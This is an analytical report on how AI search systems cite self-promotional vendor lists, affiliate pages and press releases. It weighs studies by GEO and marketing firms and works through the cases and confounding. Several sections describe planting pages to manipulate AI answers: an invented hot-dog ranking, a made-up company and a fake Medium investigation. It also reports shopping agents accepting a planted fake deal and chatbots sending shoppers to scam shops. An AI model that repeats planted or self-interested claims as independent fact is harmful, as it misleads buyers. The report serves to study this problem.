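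Tang and colleagues studied a Chinese network of accounts that appear to publish paid promotions. They bought two articles about a fictitious company from a generative engine optimization (GEO) firm and noted which accounts published them. They then searched for the names of other clients promoted on those accounts, which led them to more accounts and more clients. In total, they analysed 1,985 accounts with 466,357 apparent promotions. The median account on Bilibili had 9 followers. The two articles they bought are the only promotions they know were paid for. They inferred the rest from patterns such as several accounts promoting the same brand within a day.

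All nine AI systems the researchers tested cited pages connected to the network. The network's accounts had written 4.5% of the cited pages that they could retrieve. Counting every page that names the relevant client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages are genuine coverage.

Clients may not get what they pay for. Among 14 clients with long campaigns, those with more articles did not appear in AI answers more often, and a separate test of 40 clients also found no relation between the two. Tang and colleagues could not explain why answers named clients almost every time in some product categories and hardly ever in others.

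### The GEO trade

GEO firms sell advice, content and measurement. Moraru (2026) reports in *GEO Services Cost* that agencies charge from $10,000 to more than $50,000 a month and that tracking tools cost from $29 to more than $1,000.

A tracking tool sends a set of questions to several AI systems and records which brands and sources appear in the answers. Everything-PR's *Goodie AI* (2026) describes one that starts at $399 a month for 100 questions and five AI systems. A vendor can use these records to check whether the AI systems cite its new listicle and where its competitors are ahead.

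Investors expect this market to grow. Profound, which sells such software, raised $96 million at a valuation of $1 billion in February 2026 (Lazarus, 2026, *As AI threatens search, Profound raises $96 million*). Profound (2026) said at the time that it had more than 700 business customers, including over 10% of the Fortune 500. In September it raised another $180 million at a valuation of $1.8 billion, according to Everything-PR's *Profound Reaches $1 Billion Valuation with $96M Series C*.

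These firms benefit when companies worry about being left out of AI answers. *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT cited only 3.1% of 3,554 pages it had retrieved, which could add to this worry. Self-promotional lists suit an agency because it can produce them quickly and show the client each new citation. The citation count looks good even if the AI's answer recommends a competitor. Once one vendor has such a page, its competitors have a reason to order their own.

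Some of what the trade sells probably does little. Chen and Koudas found that question-and-answer blocks, summary boxes, structured data (labels that help software read a page) and faster loading seemed to help when they compared different websites, but not when they compared pages within a single website. This is probably because sites with these features also have other strengths, so a client who buys only the features shouldn't expect the same results.

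GEO firms use their own methods to reach potential clients. In the Chinese network, 264 accounts have published 2,628 articles since 2025 with titles that advertise GEO services. When Tang and colleagues asked AI systems which GEO firms were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one firm that the network promotes. The researchers did not establish that the articles caused these answers.

The trade also produces much of the research on comparison pages. Peec AI, Scrunch and Ahrefs all sell tracking, and Ray helps companies whose sites have lost search traffic. Their findings differ, so self-interest can't explain all of them. But none of these sellers has much reason to conclude that a company can safely ignore AI answers.

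### What commissions pay for

The best defence of affiliate publishing is that someone has to pay for testing. Hales's disclosure on Sleepopolis, which Tushnet quotes, said that referral fees helped fund the site's content and other costs. It also said that manufacturers had supplied most of the products, so the fees mainly paid for Hales's time. Readers got the reviews free, and those who bought elsewhere paid nothing towards them.

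Hales now runs NapLab, another mattress site that earns commissions. Hales's *Casper Dawn Review* gives a Casper mattress 8.15 overall, with 9.7 for response time but only 7.0 for pressure relief, and lists its thinness as a weakness. Separate scores let readers check a verdict against the measurements and make it harder to favour a product unnoticed. A commission could still influence which mattresses the site tests and how much weight it gives each score.

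Wirecutter, the New York Times's review section, earns commissions, and Bevendorff and colleagues cite it as an example of real product testing. But they found many more sites that published low-effort lists. Because a commission depends only on the sale, a site that has tested nothing receives the same $50 as one that spent weeks on the comparison.

AI answers could make it harder for testers to compete with vendors. If an agent repeats a tester's verdict and the buyer never visits the site, the tester loses the commission that would have paid for the next test. A vendor whose list influences the same answer doesn't need the visit, because it earns money when the buyer chooses its product.

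## How often AI answers cite self-promotional pages

When people ask AI research agents about business software, about one in ten citations seems to go to a self-promotional comparison page. The share is much lower for consumer goods, where affiliate pages are common instead. Published figures for software range from under 4% to 47%, largely because researchers divide by different totals.

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions about software and cites ten pages each time, which makes 1,000 citations. If 30% of the citations go to lists, and 37% of those go to self-promotional lists, then:

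> share of all citations = 0.30 × 0.37 ≈ 0.11

Self-promotional lists therefore get 111 of the 1,000 citations. A researcher could report this as 37% of lists or as 11% of citations. The share of answers that cite one is harder to predict, because the 111 citations could be in as few as 12 answers or as many as all 100.

### Four counts for software

| Study | Sample | AI services | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
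| Allsopp, for Ahrefs, published December 2025 | 750 prompts and 26,283 source links; software, products and agencies | ChatGPT | 34% of software answers cited a list from a vendor they recommended |
| Wells, for Peec AI, December 2025 to February 2026 | 232,000 citations and 13,000 lists; software only | ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot, Gemini, Google AI Mode and AI Overviews | About 11% of citations went to self-promotional lists |
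| Scrunch, as reported by Rijo, May and June 2026 | About 10,000 cited pages | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity, Google AI Mode and AI Overviews | About 10% of the pages Scrunch could classify were self-promotional lists |
| Minuttia and Convex Works, 2026 | 18,084 software questions | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and AI Overviews, plus ordinary Google search | 34% to 47% of cited lists were self-promotional |

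Allsopp's prompts resembled Google searches, such as "best crm software for enterprise". Blog lists made up 43.8% of all the source links, not counting directories such as G2. The 34% is a share of software answers, and ChatGPT gave about 35 source links per prompt. If each answer in that 34% cited just one list by a vendor it recommended, such lists would make up only about 1% of the links. The true share is probably higher, because an answer can cite several vendors' lists, and Allsopp didn't count cited lists by vendors that the answer didn't recommend.

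Ordinary Google results contained these lists even more often. Of 250 result pages for searches like "best X software", 67.6% included a list whose publisher ranked itself first. But this is weak evidence about AI answers, because Minuttia and Convex Works found that only 21% to 28% of the pages cited by AI Overviews, Gemini, Perplexity and Claude were also in Google's top ten.

Minuttia and Convex Works wrote 18,084 questions from a list of software brands. Of these questions, 11,525 asked for alternatives and 6,363 asked for a comparison, and vendors write pages specifically for such questions. Someone who asks how to stop losing customers' emails might see fewer vendors' lists, so 34% to 47% may be too high for software questions in general. The share also ranged from 12% to 76% between software categories, so the average is a poor guide to any particular purchase.

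Wells used a fixed set of software questions that named no brand, and took the 1,000 lists that the AI platforms retrieved most in each of the 12 weeks. Wells describes the 11% as a share of citations in AI search results, but also describes the sample as 232,000 citations "across 13,000 listicles", so it is unclear what the 11% is a share of. If the sample contains only citations of lists, then 11% is the self-promotional share of list citations. With lists at 30% of all citations, self-promotional lists would get about 3% of the total.

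On that reading, Wells's figure would be far below the one from Minuttia and Convex Works, although differences between the two samples could explain some of the gap. Minuttia and Convex Works report that self-promotional lists generally come from smaller sites, so a sample of the most retrieved lists probably contains fewer of them. Questions without brand names may also lead to fewer "alternatives" pages.

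Scrunch's count is easier to interpret. Of the nearly 8,000 pages it could classify, 33% were comparisons or evaluations, and the publisher ranked itself first in about 30% of those, or about 10% of all classified pages. Scrunch counted each page once, however often the AI services cited it, so this isn't quite a share of citations either. But one in ten still seems a reasonable estimate, even under a definition that requires the publisher to rank itself first.

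In Wells's data, ChatGPT's self-promotion rate was 3.6%, much lower than Google AI Mode's 10.3% and Perplexity's 10.4%. Peec AI says in its documentation that ChatGPT "filters best by far", but a simpler possible explanation is that ChatGPT uses Zapier's site less often. Zapier, which sells software that connects other applications, publishes many lists. Its site accounted for about 1% of the addresses ChatGPT used and about 8% of those the other platforms used. That seven-point difference is as large as the gap in self-promotion. Wells's matching rule would count a list that recommends Zapier at any rank, so if most of Zapier's lists do, this one site could explain nearly the whole gap.

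All these shares leave out answers that cite nothing. When Minuttia and Convex Works asked about alternatives, 55% to 100% of the answers cited the web, depending on the platform. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*, reports that ChatGPT produced most of its answers to logged-out free users without searching the web. Citation counts cannot show whether vendors' lists influenced answers that cite nothing.

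### The cited lists and the searches that find them

Minuttia and Convex Works found that 93% of the self-promotional lists they examined highlight the vendor's product, but only 16% clearly disclose that the vendor is behind the list.

The citations are spread across many vendors, and the 20 most cited received only 6% of them. This fits with smaller sites publishing many of the lists. G2 is the most consistently cited site in the same study, but a ranking of the most cited websites will miss most of these vendors because hundreds of them have only a few citations each.

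Allsopp checked 3,000 lists cited by ChatGPT and found that 35% were on sites with low authority, which roughly means that few reputable sites link to them. Many of these sites showed no sign of human involvement and seemed to exist only to collect links or citations. Of the 1,100 lists with a clear date, 79.1% were last updated in 2025, and 26% within the previous two months.

The way ChatGPT searches also favours pages about particular products. In Minuttia and Convex Works' data, 71% of its searches named exactly one product, and it often added words that suggest someone is considering a purchase. The questions partly explain this, since a request for alternatives to Zendesk already names Zendesk. When ChatGPT restricted a search to one website, it chose a vendor's site 92% of the time.

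Perplexity typically found 20 pages for an answer and cited nine. Whether it cited a page depended more on the page's position in the search results and its useful editorial features than on promotional language. A vendor therefore probably loses few citations by praising itself, as long as its page ranks well and has the details needed for the answer.

### Why consumer goods are different

For *Duplicate Content and AI Citations in 1,000 Shopify Stores*, the Shopify agency Shero asked Google AI Mode, ChatGPT and Perplexity shopping questions, such as "best gym leggings for squats", in 60 categories in July 2026. Of the 1,851 sources the answers cited, 59% were publishers such as Good Housekeeping and 2.8% were brands' own pages. The 2.8% includes ordinary product pages, so the share for self-promotional comparisons should be smaller.

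That is somewhat doubtful, because Shero may have missed some brands' pages. The 2.8% comes to about 52 sources. The three AI tools recommended brands 159 times and cited the recommended brand's own page in 31% of those cases, or about 49 times. Because the two counts are so close, Shero may have identified brand-owned pages mainly for the established Shopify brands it was already checking.

Allsopp's results for consumer products can be reconciled with Shero's. ChatGPT linked to a recommended brand's own product page in 87.2% of answers about these products. With about 35 source links per prompt, one product page in each of those answers would make up 2.5% of the links, which is close to Shero's figure. A list from a recommended brand's own site appeared in 4% of the product answers, compared with 34% for software and 17.2% for marketing and design agencies.

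The main reason, according to Allsopp, is that companies selling physical products rarely publish lists that include their competitors. They gain less from such lists than software vendors, because selling a pair of leggings earns back very little of an article's cost. Consumer goods also attract more outside reviewers, because anyone can buy and try leggings, and magazines can earn commissions on the sale. Niche software gets fewer outside reviews, which might also explain why the self-promotional share varies so much between software categories.

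Other studies of source types report very different results for both markets. For subscription software, Aleyda Solis attributes 45.7% of citations among the top sources to social media and communities, and 8.1% to competitors and alternatives. But a study by the marketing agency Ten Speed found that product pages received 24% of the citations for business products, and Reddit and YouTube only 4% (Jarboe, 2026, *Product Pages Get 24% Of AI Citations, Reddit & YouTube 4%*). Solis's method can explain at least part of the disagreement, because it looks at the most cited sources and weights them by mentions, which favours a few huge sites like YouTube over many less-cited vendors.

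For online shopping, Solis finds that news and review sites receive only 0.7% of citations, while competitors, marketplaces and retailers receive 36.6%. Shero, by contrast, puts publishers' share at 59%. The finding that brands rarely publish lists of consumer goods is better supported than any estimate of which sites are cited instead.

### Did ChatGPT stop citing lists?

In early 2026, Seer Interactive reported that ChatGPT's citations of listicles had fallen by 30% in one month. Its study, *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search*, covers more than two million citations from November 2025 to February 2026, for a fixed set of prompts in 16 industries. Seer Interactive counted any web address containing "best" or "top" as a listicle. This rule includes independent reviews as well as vendors' lists, and it misses many "alternatives to X" pages. If applied literally, it would also have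 included addresses containing "laptop" or "desktop".

The 30% drop is in the number of listicle citations, which fell from about 160,000 in December to 111,000 in January. ChatGPT's total citations also fell by 22.7%, from 931,000 to 719,000, because it cited fewer pages per answer. Listicles' share of citations fell only from 17.2% to 15.5%. If they had kept their December share, they would have received about 124,000 citations in January. So about 36,000 of the 49,000 citations were lost because ChatGPT cited fewer pages, and only about 13,000 because it moved away from listicles. In February, which the study covers only in part, the share rose back to 16.7%.

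Wells found no such decline. The self-promotional rate for ChatGPT stayed between 3% and 5% from December to February, and the other platforms' rates also changed little, apart from a slight improvement for Google AI Mode in February. Both results can be correct, because Wells measured a share and took a fixed number of lists each week. The share would stay the same if ChatGPT cited fewer pages of every kind, or cut vendors' lists and independent lists equally. The questions also differed, since Wells asked only about software.

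Seer Interactive's examples suggest that the drop in ChatGPT's citations of listicles wasn't specific to self-promotional ones. The sites it names as losing share include Forbes, NerdWallet and Software Advice, which are publishers or directories rather than vendors ranking themselves. One list that gained citations was by Inventive, which ranks its own software first but supports the ranking with user ratings from G2. The lists that gained citations tended to be recent, include 10 to 20 products and explain their methods. Seer Interactive also found that listicles held steady or gained ground in Google's AI Overviews for the same prompts.

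The 30% figure has been repeated more widely than the 1.7-point figure. Growth Memo includes the 30% fall in its evidence that the tactic may have run its course. A reader would draw a weaker conclusion from a fall of 1.7 percentage points, most of which had reversed by February.

### Affiliate pages

The best available count of affiliate pages comes from GetCited, a Berlin agency that places comparison articles on media sites. In April 2026, the agency and its partners asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews 3,334 English questions about 748 kinds of products and services, from payroll software to pet insurance (Rijo, 2026, *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds*). Software then loaded each cited page in a browser and looked for 22 signs of a commercial interest, such as a notice about commissions.

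GetCited found that 21.4% of 106,758 citations led to a page with an affiliate disclosure. Including labelled partner content, advertising and the shopping sections of news sites raised the share to 25.4%. Counting each page only once lowered the share to 20.5%, so the agents cited commercial pages more times each, on average, than other pages. The share was 29% for German questions.

These pages made up 31.1% of Perplexity's citations, 23.6% of AI Overviews' and 22.5% of ChatGPT's. However, ChatGPT had the highest share of answers citing at least one, at 91%, because it cited an average of 19 sources per answer, about twice as many as the other two. Only 5% of ChatGPT's answers drew mostly on commercial pages, compared with 17% of Perplexity's.

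The 21.4% probably undercounts affiliate pages, because the software could detect a commission only if the page disclosed it in a recognisable form. Rijo notes that nobody knows how many pages don't. False positives would inflate the figure, but a check against pages reviewed by hand found that the software was right about affiliate disclosures more than 95% of the time. Vendors' own lists are mostly a separate group, since a vendor needs no commission on its own product. Adding their 11% to the 21.4% would still be a mistake, because the two figures come from different questions.

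LQ Digital (2026) gives a slightly lower estimate. It analysed more than 100,000 AI answers and reports that brands can directly influence 18.7% of the cited sources through affiliate and content partnerships. Its press release presents these partnerships as an untapped opportunity.

A study by Muck Rack, which sells public relations software, seems to show the opposite. MediaPost's *The AI Media Arena* reports that the study found 99% of the links in AI answers go to "non-paid" sources, with journalism the largest group at 27%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with GetCited's result. Forbes earns commissions from some of its review pages, but nobody pays it to run each review, so a study could reasonably classify such a review as unpaid journalism. Corporate blogs and content, another 24% in Muck Rack's count, can also be "non-paid" even though the publisher is promoting its own product.

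### The measurers' own interests

Nearly everyone who has measured these citations sells search-marketing services. They include the tracking firms Ahrefs, Peec AI and Scrunch, the agencies Minuttia, Seer Interactive and Shero, and GetCited, which sells placements in the kind of article it counts.

These firms don't all give the same advice. Allsopp concluded that agencies and software companies should publish self-promotional lists. Wells also found that the lists were still getting citations, but advised against them because they could harm a company's reputation and search engines might penalise them.

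A firm's business seems to matter most in its choice of definition. Yext, which sells brand visibility software, reports that 86% of citations in ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity come from sources that brands control. Russell's *First-party websites, product listings dominate AI search citations* breaks this down into 44% for brands' own websites and 42% for listings. Shero's figure for brands' own pages was 2.8%. Different questions probably explain much of the gap, but each result also suits the firm that published it. Yext can tell clients they have a lot of control over AI answers, and Shero can offer to rewrite product pages that aren't cited. Search Engine Journal's *AI Tools Recommend Brands But Cite Other Sites, Data Shows* points out that Shero never tested whether such rewriting helps.

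Shero published a workbook with the sources behind each answer, so others can check its classification. That is harder with a tracking firm's private set of prompts. Another difficulty is that OpenAI's API, the interface through which other software uses its models, doesn't exactly reproduce ChatGPT's citations. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, reports that the two cited the same website more often than the same page. The exact page matters for studies of self-promotion because a vendor's site can contain both a technical manual and a list that ranks the vendor first.

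Copying makes the evidence seem more plentiful than it is. GetCited's data had already appeared in May 2026 under its research partner's name, so readers could mistake one study for two. Texta's *Self-Promotional Listicles in AI Search* gives the same sample size as Peec AI's study, 232,000 citations, but lists self-promotion rates for whole industries, including 4.2% for healthcare and 18.2% for consumer products. Peec AI's study covered only software and contains no such rates. Texta also ranks consumer products above business software, which contradicts Allsopp's ranking.

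Academic papers often depend on the same firms. *User First Intelligence* (2026) found 456 scholarly works whose title or abstract names Ahrefs, Semrush or Similarweb, three large sellers of search data. In a sample of 120, 82% to 87% used a vendor's figures as data, and nearly nine in ten of those relied on a single vendor. A citation rate in a journal may therefore come from one company's unchecked count.

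## Documented cases of recommendations resting on interested pages

Citation counts measure how often AI answers cite pages whose publishers stand to gain, but not whether those pages changed a recommendation. Journalists and marketing firms have published a few cases that bear on this question. The main question in each case is what the agent would have answered without the page.

### Shopify's lists

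In a June 2026 article in The Atlantic, *Your Search Results Are Getting Sloptimized*, the journalist Will Oremus reported asking ChatGPT for the "best way to set up an online storefront". ChatGPT named Shopify as the first option and listed Shopify's own rankings among its sources. Shopify had published at least 60 ranked lists of e-commerce platforms and software, and it always put itself first, though the companies below it varied.

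The lists are on Shopify's own blog, so anyone who opens one can see who publishes it. Someone who reads only ChatGPT's answer would have to look through the sources to find out. Shopify declined to comment.

Oremus treats the citations only as a clue to how ChatGPT reached its answer. Shopify is one of the best-known companies in its field, so ChatGPT could have named it from training data or from independent reviews. As Chen and colleagues found with cars, a model can list famous brands that its search results don't support.

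Some made-up rates show how much this matters. Suppose ChatGPT names Shopify first in 95% of its answers when it can find Shopify's lists, and in 90% when it can't. If the lists never put ChatGPT off Shopify, the share of recommendations that depend on them is:

> (rate with the page − rate without it) / rate with the page = (0.95 − 0.90) / 0.95 ≈ 5%

ChatGPT would have made the other 95% of those recommendations anyway. If ChatGPT named an unknown company in 20% of answers with a list and in none without it, 100% of that company's recommendations would depend on its list, though the famous company would still get far more recommendations.

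Ray reports that Shopify once had more than 100 such articles and appears to be removing many of them. The removals may provide part of the missing experiment on whether these articles affect ChatGPT's recommendations. If ChatGPT keeps naming Shopify first after the articles are gone, its recommendation probably didn't depend on them, although they may already be in its training data.

Oremus's result is a single answer, so anyone who tries this should ask the question many times. The marketing agency Fractl found that roughly half of the suggested brands changed when researchers asked the same question twice, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026).

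Oremus also found at least six lists in which the design platform Figma ranks its own products first, and nearly 300 self-promotional lists from ClickUp. ClickUp did not respond. A Figma spokesperson called the company's lists "one way we help people understand what Figma does" and how it compares with other tools. The lists may do that, but this doesn't explain why Figma comes first. The lists alone also don't show that they influenced any AI answer.

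### An invented hot dog champion

In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, a subject chosen because there was nothing else to find on it. The ranking appeared on a personal website with little traffic, put Germain first, and listed results from a South Dakota contest that never happened. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating it to people who asked, as Germain explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

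Google's answer put Germain first among half a dozen journalists and mentioned the victory in South Dakota, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times report republished by the Miami Herald. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Claude did not repeat the claim, but it was unclear whether Claude was more discerning or just slower to pick up the page.

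Germain had made up the contest, so no AI system could have named its winner before the page appeared, and every answer that repeated the result can be attributed to the page. Germain had the same conflict of interest as a vendor that ranks itself first, and didn't hide it, since the winner and the site's owner had the same name.

Germain did the same with an invented ranking of traffic police by hula-hooping skill. When the Scientific American host searched for it during the interview, Google's AI Overview named officers who don't exist. The result probably wasn't a fluke, since this was the second success and it happened in front of a witness.

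The test is weaker evidence about shopping. A Google spokesperson told the New York Times that most such examples are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". The objection is reasonable, because many pages compete to answer a question about help desk software, while only Germain's page answered his. Narrow product questions fall somewhere in between, and a vendor whose list is the only page that fits such a question is in much the same position as Germain.

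A new claim may not appear in an AI's answers if even a few other pages support a competing one. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article naming herself the winner of a later contest, but the AI kept naming Germain. Germain says this was because several other pages had by then repeated the South Dakota result, including the BBC article, which said it was false. If so, an article that debunks a claim can end up supporting it. But this was one attempt, and nobody tested the explanation.

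The false answers did not last. When Gizmodo asked later, Google answered that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT first made up a hypothetical podium, but when pressed it attributed the claim to a single misleading or humorous source. Publicity probably helped, because both systems could by then find articles about the hoax. A vendor's list of accounting software is unlikely to get such coverage.

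### Gummies, clinics and gold

Germain's investigation, as summarised by Gizmodo, also included real products. One AI answer falsely described a brand's cannabis gummies as "free from side effects". Answers about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey and the best gold IRA companies (a gold IRA is a US retirement account that holds gold) came directly from press releases promoting companies that ranked highly in those answers.

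The false claim about the gummies, like the invented contest, is a clue to its source. An independent medical source would be unlikely to say that cannabis has no side effects, so the claim probably came from the brand or another seller. But the claim is about safety and doesn't show that the AI preferred this brand to others.

The questions about clinics and gold companies are closer to ordinary shopping questions, and a bad choice of either could cost a buyer far more than a bad choice of help desk software. The AI's answers drew on press releases, but a clinic that issues one may also have good reviews elsewhere, and the AI might have chosen it anyway. Gizmodo doesn't name the clinics or companies, so readers can't check whether they deserved to be recommended. It also doesn't say whether the answers identified their sources as press releases.

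Germain told Scientific American that some answers to financial questions drew on sponsored content. These answers are the closest to a documented case of pay-for-placement. Showing that the payment affected them would require finding out who paid and comparing the answers with and without the sponsored pages.

In the same interview, Germain recalled a study in which ChatGPT cited a company's self-ranking blog post in about 44% of cases. This looks like Allsopp's 43.8%, but that figure is the share of source links that led to blog lists of all kinds, including those by publishers with nothing to sell.

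### Invented companies

ConsumerAffairs reports that the marketing agency Fractl made up a company and that AI models recommended it in up to 100% of test runs. A fictional company has no customers or reputation, so the models' information about it presumably came from Fractl. The 100% figure is the highest rate, and others may have been much lower. Fractl also benefits from the result, because it can tell clients that published content gets a brand recommended.

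Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes an invented brand whose official FAQ conflicted with a fake investigation posted on Medium, where anyone can publish. Gemini, Grok, Google's AI Mode, Perplexity and Copilot all repeated the founder's name and company location given in the fake investigation. Because these details were fictional, there is little doubt that they came from it.

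Another model never repeated the false stories, but it also never used the brand's own website. This approach protects buyers from hoaxes but also excludes real new companies from the answers.

In this test, the brand's own page influenced the models' answers less than other pages did. An interested party may therefore gain more from a page that looks independent than from a list on its own blog, and readers would find the conflict of interest much harder to spot. But Ahrefs tested what the models said about one company, not which of several companies they recommended, and a model could get a founder's name wrong and still recommend the same companies.

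### Affiliate pages and shopping agents

Cases involving affiliate pages are easy to find but hard to interpret. Rijo reports that 86% of AI answers about the best products in GetCited's study cited at least one commercial source, and that TechRadar and Forbes Advisor led the affiliate-heavy sites. A Forbes Advisor link below a recommendation is therefore one example of the commercial citations found in most such answers.

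A convincing case would have to show that an affiliate site changed its ranking because its commissions changed, and that the AI answer changed with the ranking. None of the published AI cases shows either step. Casper alleged the first in its dispute with Sleepopolis, years before AI answers existed.

*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a test in which nine AI models made 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. The models accepted a plainly fake offer on 37% of the trips, though Claude Opus never did. The cause is fairly clear because the testers planted the offer. The large difference between models also suggests that AI shopping agents don't inevitably fall for fake deals. But a model can reject a fake deal without having to notice that a comparison's author sells the winning product.

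Kaufman's case is still the closest to an agent researching a purchase. The agent took its information about Zendesk from two competitors' blogs, but its task was to collect prices and features, so it recommended nothing. The other cases mostly concern short chatbot answers. A deep-research agent may read dozens of pages for one report, and could find more independent tests or just more vendors' lists.

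### How strong the cases are

| Case | Interested page | Could a reader of the page see the interest? | Evidence that the page caused the answer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot dog ranking | Germain's website | Yes, the owner ranked himself first | Strong | A question that buyers ask |
| Invented brand | Fake investigation on Medium | No | Strong for the false details | A choice between products |
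| Invented company | Fractl's material | Not reported | Fairly strong | The range of results below 100% |
| Cannabis gummies | Probably the brand's own claims | Not reported | Moderate | Proof of the source, and a choice between brands |
| Clinics and gold IRAs | Press releases | Not reported | Moderate for the text, weak for the choice | The same questions without the releases |
| Shopify | Shopify's blog | Yes, from the address | Weak | Repeated answers without the lists |

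The evidence gets weaker as the cases get closer to real shopping. When experimenters invent a subject, they can be sure which page caused an AI's answer because no other pages cover it, but many pages are usually relevant to a buyer's question. The best evidence would come from a real but little-known product. Researchers could ask an AI about it many times, publish a list that ranks it first, ask again, and then remove the list to see whether the recommendations stop.

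The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI company, to check Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 searches. The Miami Herald reports that in February 2026, 56% of the correct answers linked to websites that did not completely support them, up from 37% in October. The searches were factual questions rather than requests for product recommendations, Oumi used its own AI to judge the answers, and Google says the benchmark contains errors. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a statement came from the page linked beside it. Ray has also collected many cases in which Google cited a vendor's list and recommended only that vendor's competitors.

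### Fraudulent shops

Chatbots also send shoppers to fake shops, and news articles sometimes report this alongside the hot dog test. In September 2026, Podqi, which protects brands against counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, including Lululemon and Birkenstock. It asked where to buy a brand, whether it ships abroad and which regional websites it has. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

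Podqi counted a site as risky if it impersonated a brand, seemed to sell counterfeits or had an abandoned address that a scammer could take over. Antipov (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that the count of answers with risky sites included those that mentioned a site only to warn against it. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% included it without comment and 9% advised against it. About 9% of all 6,795 answers contained a risky site, so roughly 5%, or 350 answers, recommended one.

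Risky sites appeared most often in answers to questions about regional shops and international delivery, at 16%. In one of these answers, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and vouched for its goods. Answers about well-known brands contained risky sites about half as often as answers about smaller brands.

The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds in the same month, so the figures may already be out of date. Podqi, which sells protection against this problem, wrote the questions itself, and the study doesn't show how many people visited the sites or lost money. Google and OpenAI said they were still improving their accuracy and their defences against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its results in independent tests but acknowledged that no service is perfectly accurate.

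Scammers have also copied the websites of familiar retailers. Android Authority reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found clones of the shoe seller Russell & Bromley's website in ChatGPT's shopping results after the chain had stopped trading as an independent retailer.

In these cases the shopper has usually chosen the brand already, and the AI gets the seller's identity wrong. Shopify, by contrast, publishes its lists under its own name, and a customer who follows the recommendation gets a working product. A check that a website belongs to the company it names would catch the fake Stüssy shop but approve all 60 of Shopify's lists.

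## Whether being cited gets a vendor recommended

A vendor whose list is cited in an AI answer cannot tell from the citation alone whether the list got its product recommended, because the AI might have named the product anyway. The BBC's hot dog champion clearly would not have been named without the list, but nobody knows whether Shopify would have been.

No published study of ordinary vendors directly compares how often agents recommend a product when its maker has published a comparison list and when it hasn't. Most studies compare answers that cite such a list with answers that don't, or look only at answers that cite one. On the evidence so far, a citation probably makes a little-known vendor much more likely to be mentioned, but only slightly more likely to be recommended.

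### Cited and left out

For a study published in June 2026, Ray had Claude collect Google's AI Overviews for 100 queries such as "best help desk software" on April 15, May 15 and June 8. Eighty of the queries produced an AI Overview. Google cited 323 self-promotional lists in these answers, and in 224 cases (69%) it did not recommend the list's publisher.

For "best survey software", Google cited two self-promotional lists by Pollfish, a survey company, but recommended Qualtrics, SurveyMonkey, Google Forms and Typeform instead of Pollfish. Pollfish recommends all four in its article, and Google cited that article as a source for each.

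Ray concludes that such a list can act as a vote for the publisher's competitors, which is plausible because praise of a rival is better evidence than self-praise. But these four are among the best-known survey tools, and Google might well have recommended them without Pollfish's list. Showing that the list helped Typeform would require the same missing comparison as showing that a list helps its publisher.

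The 69% doesn't show that the lists failed, either. Google recommended the publisher in the other 99 cases, or 31%. If it would have recommended these vendors only 5% of the time without their lists, the lists raised the rate about sixfold, but if it would have recommended them 31% of the time anyway, the lists made no difference. Ray doesn't report how often Google recommended the same vendors in answers that didn't cite their lists.

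The sample is also smaller than it looks. The 323 citations come from 80 queries, about four per query, and Ray doesn't specify whether a list that Google cited on all three dates counts once or three times. With 323 independent observations, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. But if Google favours the same few brands whenever someone asks about survey software, the citations for that query are close to a single observation. With 80 independent observations, the margin would be 10 points, for a range of 59% to 79%, so Google would still have left out most of the publishers.

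### Confounding by fame

A confounder is something that affects both of the things a study compares. Fame is the obvious one here, because a famous vendor may get more citations and more recommendations.

Suppose agents answer 100 questions relevant to a famous vendor and 100 relevant to an obscure one, and that the vendors' lists have no effect on recommendations. Agents recommend the famous vendor in 90% of answers and the obscure one in 10%, whether or not they cite that vendor's list. They cite the famous vendor's list in 80 answers and the obscure vendor's in 20.

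| | Answers that cite the vendor's list | Answers that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Famous vendor recommended | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
| Obscure vendor recommended | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| Both together | 74 of 100 | 26 of 100 |

Someone who saw only the bottom row would think that a citation nearly triples a vendor's chances of being recommended. Differences in vendors' fame can also make lists look useless. Minuttia and Convex Works found that many self-promotional lists come from smaller sites, so the vendors in Ray's sample may be ones that Google would seldom recommend anyway.

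### The same question with and without the citation

Besides counting self-promotional lists, Scrunch measured whether vendors are recommended more often in answers that cite their lists. Rijo explains that, to control for fame, Scrunch held the prompt, the brand and the AI assistant fixed, then compared answers that cited the brand's list with answers that didn't. For example, if Perplexity cites Alder's list in 8 of 20 answers to one question, Scrunch compares those 8 with the other 12, because Alder is equally famous in both groups.

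Assistants recommended the publisher in about 7% of answers that cited its list and about 4% of answers that didn't. They mentioned the publisher in 39% and 19% of those answers, respectively.

A vendor might still have become more popular during the six weeks of data collection, which would raise both its citations and its recommendations. To check, Scrunch removed every answer that cited the list. It then split the remaining answers by whether the assistant cited the list in a later answer to the same question. A later citation can't influence an earlier answer, so any gap between these two groups must have another cause. The gap was a quarter to a third the size of the original gap. Rijo estimates that the citation itself accounts for about two percentage points of the increase in recommendations.

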